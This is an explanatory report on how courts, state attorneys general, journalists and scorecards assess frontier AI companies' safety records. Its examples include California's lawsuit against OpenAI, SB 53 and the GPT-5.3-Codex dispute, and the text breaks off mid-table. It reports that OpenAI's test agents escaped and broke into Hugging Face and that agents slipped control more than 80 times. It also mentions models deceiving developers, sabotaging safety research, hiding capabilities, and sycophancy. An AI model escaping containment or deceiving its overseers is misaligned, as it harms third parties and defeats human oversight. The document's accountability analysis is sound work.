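# How lawsuits, journalism and public reporting examine the safety records of frontier AI companies

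## What a company's safety record is and who examines it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make public promises about how they will keep those models from doing harm. Courts, state officials, journalists, former employees and outside researchers compare those promises with what the companies did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made such a comparison when he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that run on a model and act on computers by themselves) had escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement,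 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that such statements were misleading. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

A company's safety record is what outsiders can document about its conduct on safety. It covers what the company promised, what it did, what went wrong and what it said afterwards, though public argument tends to conflate these. In the July case, OpenAI had promised controlled testing. What it did is mostly still in dispute because the company holds the evidence. What went wrong was the break-in, which OpenAI announced that same month. Afterwards it called the attack a "warning shot" and pledged more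 isolated test environments and more money for intervening quickly when agents misbehave, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Others can check whether it keeps these new promises.

Companies publish their promises, but most of their practice happens out of public view, so their safety records have large gaps. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies from public documents. A zero meant only that they had not found enough public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, so some may have kept their word without disclosing it.

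### The promises and where companies write them down

The commitments that Wang and colleagues scored date from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find faults before release (red-teaming), share information about dangers, protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study harms to society, and apply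 AI to problems such as disease and climate change. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment and, as Wang and colleagues point out, no system for monitoring whether companies kept them.

The sixth commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), on public reporting, is the most useful to outsiders. Companies agree to publish a report with every significant new public release, covering the safety tests they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies usually call this report a system card. It is often the only detailed public account of a model's testing, and the company selling the model writes it. The commitment also lets a company withhold results on dangerous capabilities when publishing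 them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, but outsiders can't check how a company uses it.

The July 2023 version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company whose best model trailed its rivals' could release one model after another without owing a report. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. Both versions tie the reports to public releases, so they don't cover an experimental model that a company runs only in its own laboratory. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

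The next set of promises covered earlier stages of a model's development. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists most of the large American developers, Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not signed at the White House. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Signatories agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or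 deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to put its approach in writing before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to publicly explain any changes to it and the reasons for them.

That written policy is a safety framework. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with one. By their account, a full framework would explain how the company looks for risks, how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk, what safeguards it will apply, and who inside the company makes decisions and who checks them. The core is an if-then rule. For example, the company should say in advance which protections must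 be in place if tests show that a model could give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, and how it will tell whether those protections work. If it can't get them to work, it should pause.

Few frameworks are that definite. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its rules.

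The wording of these frameworks has begun to have legal consequences. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as one. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In an early dispute over such wording, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the group believed OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the safeguards were not required because the model had shown no ability to work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it has no definitive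 way to measure that ability and relies on substitute tests.

### Who can demand evidence and who can only ask

A private plaintiff, for example a bereaved family or a business rival, starts with the evidence they already have, such as chat logs, emails and the company's public statements. They can demand internal documents and question employees under oath only after they sue, during the stage of the lawsuit called discovery.

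State attorneys general can usually start earlier. They enforce consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead the public or treat it unfairly. These laws generally let them issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, before suing. OpenAI received one on 12 June 2026. It covered documents on advertising, user retention, health data, minors and seniors, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The coalition behind the investigation includes 42 state attorneys general, according to the headline of *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

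A company may not produce all the documents a subpoena demands. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and he alleges in the lawsuit that the company produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. When a company does not comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, which takes time.

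Attorneys general also write letters, which have much less force. After the July attack, a group of them wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A letter cannot make a company stop testing. The demand to keep records has more force, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

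Voters elect most state attorneys general, and these officials announce their cases with voters in mind. Bonta's press release is titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI has been their main target so far. Eight of them sued it on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Virginia and Oregon have also sued several of Musk's companies over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

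The Federal Trade Commission is the most important federal agency for misleading claims. It can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and order companies to file special reports on their business even when it suspects no particular violation. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn nothing until the agency sues or settles. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and take testimony under oath, usually in public, while individual members can only send letters. Committees cannot hold a company liable or award damages.

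Reporters cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. They work from interviews, leaks, court filings and public-records requests, which reach government agencies but not private companies. Research and campaign groups also lack this power, but some ask officials who have it to act. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal under which his office had let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) based the request on evidence then coming out in Musk v. Altman, a private lawsuit. Once one party forces evidence into the open, others who could not have demanded it often use it.

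### Allegations, sworn statements, findings and settlements

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations, which are claims about what happened that the plaintiff hopes to prove. Bonta's lawyers make their allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes to be true but does not claim to have seen firsthand. Newspapers report complaints at length on the day of filing, when the defendant has responded with at most a paragraph from a spokesman, so the allegations are often both the best-known and the least tested part of a case.

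A sworn statement is stronger evidence than an unsworn one, partly because the witness can be prosecuted for lying. It may be a written declaration, testimony at trial, or a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness before trial and record the answers. In a deposition or at trial, the other side can also question the witness. Witnesses can still misremember or slant their answers, and two of them can contradict each other under oath.

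Only a judge or jury makes a finding, which is a conclusion of fact reached after hearing the evidence. Early in most large cases, the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the suit, and news reports regularly mistake the ruling on that request for a finding. To make that ruling, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the judge refuses to dismiss the suit, the case continues, but no one has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

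In most civil cases, the plaintiff must prove a claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder. A civil finding against an AI company is therefore serious evidence, but it could still be wrong. A verdict in the company's favor does not prove that the company was careful, because the plaintiff may have fallen just short of the standard or lost for a reason unrelated to safety, such as suing too late.

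Many cases never get that far because the parties settle. A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute, typically with the company paying money or changing a practice without admitting wrongdoing. Companies settle both strong and weak cases because trials are expensive and make internal documents public, so a settlement alone is poor evidence of what happened. If a judge adopts the terms as a court order, a court can enforce any safety promise in them, unlike the promises the company made at the White House or in Seoul.

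### Three questions to ask of any piece of evidence

Much of the evidence about AI companies is never presented in court, and legal status does not determine how much a piece of evidence is worth. Readers can judge any of it by asking who produced it, whether the company could respond to it, and whether it shows a broken promise, a dangerous practice, or actual harm.

Companies and their critics both have an interest in how a safety record looks, so it matters who produced the evidence. OpenAI reported on its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before the French summit, while a plaintiff's lawyers quote the emails that help their client. Facts that embarrass the party supplying them deserve more trust. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,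 and it had little reason to exaggerate. But the public knows the number only from an opponent's court filing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

A company's ability to answer an allegation depends on where the allegation appears. It can hardly rebut an anonymous account that leaves out dates and names. It can comment on a news story, though usually briefly and on a deadline. At trial, it can cross-examine the witness and call its own. A company's silence is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because lawyers routinely tell clients with pending cases to say nothing.

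The last question separates broken promises, dangerous practices and actual harm, which often occur together. Publishing a system card a month late, for instance, can break a promise without hurting anyone. A company can also cause harm in an area where it promised nothing, and a dangerous practice may go on for years without an accident. The law separates them too. Deception claims depend on what a company told people, public nuisance claims on danger or interference to a whole community, and wrongful-death suits on whether the company's conduct caused a particular death. Bonta has brought both a deception claim and a nuisance claim. If a judge decided that OpenAI's assurances about oversight were too vague to mislead anyone, the deception claim could fail while the nuisance claim went ahead.

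## Checking whether companies keep their published commitments

Researchers can check a published promise without a subpoena. They can read what a company said it would do, look for signs that it did so, and publish the results as a scorecard, an outside assessment that grades companies against a fixed list of criteria. Four scorecards between them cover the White House commitments, the safety frameworks, general safety practice, and transparency. A low score can mean that a company promised little, published little about keeping its promise, or behaved badly, and the score alone doesn't show which. People nevertheless often quote the scores as if they all measured safety.

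### How a promise becomes a score

The White House commitments are hard to grade as written. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned this into four yes-or-no indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. They did the same with the other seven commitments, taking the wording from the White House text, and ended up with 30 indicators.

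They then decided what would count as a yes. To get a yes on the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers looked for evidence in each company's main documents, such as system cards, research papers and product policies. They also ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service, for every pairing of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They accepted only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to assess it.

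Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings, giving a 1 where the documents showed the company had done what the indicator describes and a 0 otherwise. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. With that much initial disagreement, a gap of one or two indicators between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

The last step is to add up the points. OpenAI's score works out like this:

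| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | A program to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | |
| Labeling AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 3 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
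| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand the technology |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI's score of 25 out of 30 is 83.3%. Every indicator counts the same, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for reporting flaws have two and make up less than 7%. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would score about 85%, so the weighting hardly affects its result. It could matter more for a company that did well on some commitments and badly on others.

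### What a zero means

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, at 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier AI, took the top six places. That may be because they take the commitments more seriously, but the commitments also suit them better. Several of the other companies largely don't develop their own models, so a promise to guard unreleased model weights hardly applies to them.

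Companies scored worst on that promise. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The paper's abstract puts the average at 17% and its results section puts it at 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven companies at zero and the other five at no more than two points out of three, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

The score depends on what companies disclosed about how they protect their model weights. A company that has strict access controls but keeps quiet about them, because the details might help a thief, gets the same zero as a company with no protection. The scores therefore don't show whether most AI companies leave their models unprotected.

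A zero is stronger evidence that a company isn't doing something when the company would have little reason to keep quiet about it. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4% and eight zeros. A reward program works only if people know about it, so a company that has one has good reason to advertise it. If researchers can't find the program, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't cover AI.

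Public reporting is different because the company promised to publish. If OpenAI published no adequate account of its model's limitations, it broke that part of its promise, whatever it knew or did internally. So the two points OpenAI lost for public reporting are stronger evidence of a broken promise than the one it lost for insider threats, though each point lowered its score by the same 3.3 percentage points. The researchers may have missed a document, since they complain that companies bury important pages several layers deep on their websites.

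A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, partly because those that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that conflicted with the commitment. That rule is defensible for a scorecard, but it means that OpenAI's score doesn't measure the share of its promises that it kept.

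### Grading the promise itself

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the text of the twelve safety frameworks to see what they commit companies to doing. They used 65 weighted criteria and allowed partial credit. On whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, for example, Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies got nothing.

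Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | What the framework should explain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company looks for known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% |
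| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Measuring the risk from a new kind of model is harder, and even a framework that combined the best existing practices would score only 39% in that area.

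Phrases like "may consider" are one of several kinds of vague wording that make it hard to prove a company broke its own rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would qualify. A company that promised to act when a risk becomes severe can do nothing and say it never judged the risk to be severe. Several companies also measure risk relative to what their competitors have released, so their standards could all slip together without anyone breaking a promise. And companies tend to promise that they will develop safeguards, which leaves nothing specific to check until the danger arrives.

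This study therefore can't show whether any company complied. Its stated limitations include that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company actually does, and that the study looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Combining the two kinds of score is also awkward, because a vague framework is easier to keep than a precise one, which gives critics many more ways to show that the company broke it.

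### Grading everything at once

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to grade companies' promises, disclosure and conduct together. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The newest edition appeared in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. They had no fixed weights, so each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

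| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

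The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. A C+ is 2.3 on the index's scale and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that, so its drop to a C may reflect almost no change. The institute also added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition. The weakest domain was preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, in which no company got better than a D+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because of its broad tests and its use of outside testers, but it earned that lead before its agents escaped from one of those tests.

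The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Answering may also raise a company's score, because completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators and a company that explains its whistleblowing policy gives reviewers something to credit. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies report truthfully.

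Some indicators come closer to measuring conduct. Reviewers looked at how the companies' models performed on safety tests such as Stanford's HELM, and at how the companies responded to serious incidents. A company can't improve those results just by publishing a better policy, though one reviewer warned that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Other indicators have little to do with conduct, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could test its models very carefully and still disagree with that statement.

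The index is also harder to check than the White House study. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with the reasons for them. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the averages but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether seven reviewers agreed on a C or split between Bs and Ds.

### Grading disclosure on its own

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by measuring only what companies disclose. It is the newest edition of a yearly index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the data and energy that went into a model to the company's policy on whistleblowers. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and compiled reports themselves for the six that didn't, including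 Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Other evidence suggests that companies also became less open. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company and one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but did not in 2025.

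A company's score can depend heavily on what is assessed. IBM got 95 for transparency but 53.3% on the White House commitments, where it had no points for protecting model weights. OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments but was in a middle group on transparency that averaged 36.

The four scorecards are also less independent than they look. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study borrowed its method from an earlier edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute based the safety frameworks domain of its scorecard on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between two of these scorecards about a company may therefore reflect a shared judgment about what matters.

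### The case for the companies

The assessors acknowledge much of what companies could say in their defense. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could weaken its security by describing it in full, and that it may not be free to publish what it has shared with governments or other companies. They reply that each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could presumably say more without revealing anything sensitive. That seems right, within limits. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat program with little risk, but showing outsiders that the program works would be much harder, and assessors have no good way to request that evidence in a scorecard.

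Companies can also argue that their frameworks are new and need room to change. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their rules, and that vague wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. But they point out that a company adopting every commitment that some AI company has already made would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these commitments is therefore possible, though no company has yet tried to adopt them all.

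Scorecards also can't use a growing share of the evidence, because it isn't public. Partnership on AI observes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that companies increasingly share information in private, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. It argues that private disclosure can't replace public disclosure. A company could in principle tell regulators more each year while its public score fell.

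### How California made frameworks binding

For most of this period, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than a bad grade, unless a state could show that it had deceived consumers. California changed this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must now follow the frameworks they publish and explain in them how they will prevent catastrophic risks from their models. The law defines these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). The frameworks must also cover models used only internally, which the White House promise of public reports did not cover.

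SB 53 also forbids companies to make misleading statements about whether they are complying. This matters because of the vagueness Stelling and colleagues found. A company whose framework says it "may consider" a safeguard can skip the safeguard without breaking its commitment. But if it then tells the public that the safeguard is in place, that statement is false even though the commitment was vague.

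SB 53 leaves each company to decide most of what it promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor because a company must adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, but can choose the plan and change it as needed. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write ones that are hard to violate. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Outside groups can bring him evidence, and the law protects employees who report dangers, but a watchdog group can't collect the penalty itself.

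### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex only weeks after the law took effect. Fortune reported that when OpenAI released the model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, and was treating it as "high" as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

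A "high" rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, and the company added some. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, set up automated monitors for suspicious activity, and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures guard against people misusing the model. The Midas Project found that OpenAI lacked safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

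OpenAI's defense that the model lacked long-range autonomy depends on how one reads the framework. The company reads it as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" such autonomy, and it cited its substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts to rule out that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

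Outsiders can check only part of this. They can read the framework and judge whether it required the safeguards, but they can't check whether the model lacked autonomy, because OpenAI chose the tests and its own staff interpreted the results. The public record does show that OpenAI published its narrower reading when it released the model, in the accompanying document. If the attorney general or a court accepted that, a company could wait to clarify an unclear promise until it became inconvenient, and the duty to follow a framework would be much weaker.

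No official answer has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), published after the Hugging Face attack, reports no ruling on the complaint and calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose what to put in the framework, but since January SB 53 has required the company to follow it.

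The attack undercut OpenAI's February argument, at least for its newer models, which had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The attack also started a second argument over wording. Above "high", the framework has a "critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify. But Johnston admitted that the phrase could let OpenAI argue otherwise, since the flaws the agents exploited may not have included the most severe kind. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the definition, a spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical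 report.

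## State lawsuits that call safety claims deceptive

Every state has consumer-protection laws that cover almost anything a business sells, whereas SB 53 applies in one state and covers only catastrophic risks. By late October 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws over what it told people about ChatGPT's safety. These cases depend heavily on the company's own statements, and a help page for parents can matter more than a safety framework because it is written for the people who use the product.

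### What a state has to prove

State laws differ in their wording, but most resemble the test in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. Under that test, a business's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect a decision such as whether to buy or use the product. Florida law requires judges to give the FTC's interpretations great weight, and Arizona law lets judges use them as a guide.

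Suppose a chatbot company tells parents that its teen mode blocks conversations about self-harm, but the block fails in one of every five long conversations. The claim is likely to mislead, because a reasonable parent would take "blocks" to mean that the filter nearly always works. It is also material, because parents would consider it when deciding whether to let a child use the product, and the FTC generally treats health and safety claims as material. If the company had said nothing about the filter while knowing that it often failed, the state would have to argue that the silence misled people. In either case, a warning deep in the terms of service might not protect the company, because courts look at the overall impression.

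In many states the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone believed the claim or came to harm. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act applies whether or not a person "has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Iowa can get an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against a false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive. But when a company conceals a fact, Arizona must show that it intended others to rely on the concealment, and parts of the Kansas law cover only false claims that a business knew, or had reason to know, were false.

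A state that sues over deceptive safety claims doesn't have to prove that a chatbot's answers caused what a particular person did, which is the hardest question in the suits over individual deaths. It could also win large penalties without proving large losses. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The maximum penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. For example, it would be $1 billion if the court counted 100,000 misled users, but $100,000 if it counted ten misleading statements.

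### Praise too vague to be false

Courts don't punish praise that is too vague to be false, which lawyers call puffery. "Safety is our priority" is usually puffery. A company can sincerely put safety first and still be bad at it, so it's hard to think of a document that would disprove the statement. "Every model is tested before release" is a claim of fact, and one untested model disproves it. But a company that ran one quick test on each model could call the claim literally true, and a state would have to argue that reasonable people expect more from the word "tested".

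Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In a federal false-advertising case that Pizza Hut brought against Papa John's, an appeals court decided in 2000 that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought. A state suing an AI company might also need to point to surrounding statements that give a vague slogan a definite meaning, and then show that the claim mattered to consumers.

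An age rating is much easier to challenge in court than a slogan, because a court can compare the app with the rating criteria. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued TikTok over its app's "12+" rating, which indicated that adult content in the app was infrequent. She alleged that such content was frequent and that the app should have been rated "17+", according to State AG Report, a legal news site.

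### Florida sues first

Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's page for parents, which describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind". The first numbered paragraph, which reads in full "Not so", rejects that description.

That is effective writing, but the phrase is close to puffery, because a company can build a product with safety in mind and still build a dangerous one. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI put the phrase on a page about parental controls, where a parent would read it as an assurance that the product was suitable for a child. The state also accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and disregarding warnings from inside and outside the company, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led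 lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If internal documents support that accusation, the exact meaning of "in mind" will matter much less.

Florida filed the 83-page lawsuit in a state court in Highlands County, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The suit names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally, and contains ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida alleges deception under the state's consumer law, as well as negligence, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation and strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took care. Fraud is harder to prove than consumer deception, since it generally requires a knowingly false statement that someone relied on. Because Florida makes several claims,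 it can lose on one and continue with the others.

Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the company's gains from the alleged conduct, and an injunction. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, the injunction would ban misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. In mid-October, the claims by Florida and the states that followed it were still undecided.

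### The eight suits of October

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight complaints and finds that the states share lawyers and that large passages are identical. This overlap makes the agreement among eight attorneys general from both parties weaker corroboration than eight independently written complaints would be. Filing separately gives the states several chances to win, since a ruling in Idaho doesn't bind a judge in Iowa. It also means that eight courts could interpret the same sentences differently.

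The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The statements they cite vary widely in kind, and some would be much easier to prove false than others. The table draws on Bernard and Hendrix and on the longer Associated Press account in Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The last column gives an assessment of each claim that is not based on a court ruling.

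| What OpenAI allegedly led people to believe | What the states set against it | How well a court could check it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | Partly. Errors can be counted, but the phrase sets no error rate |
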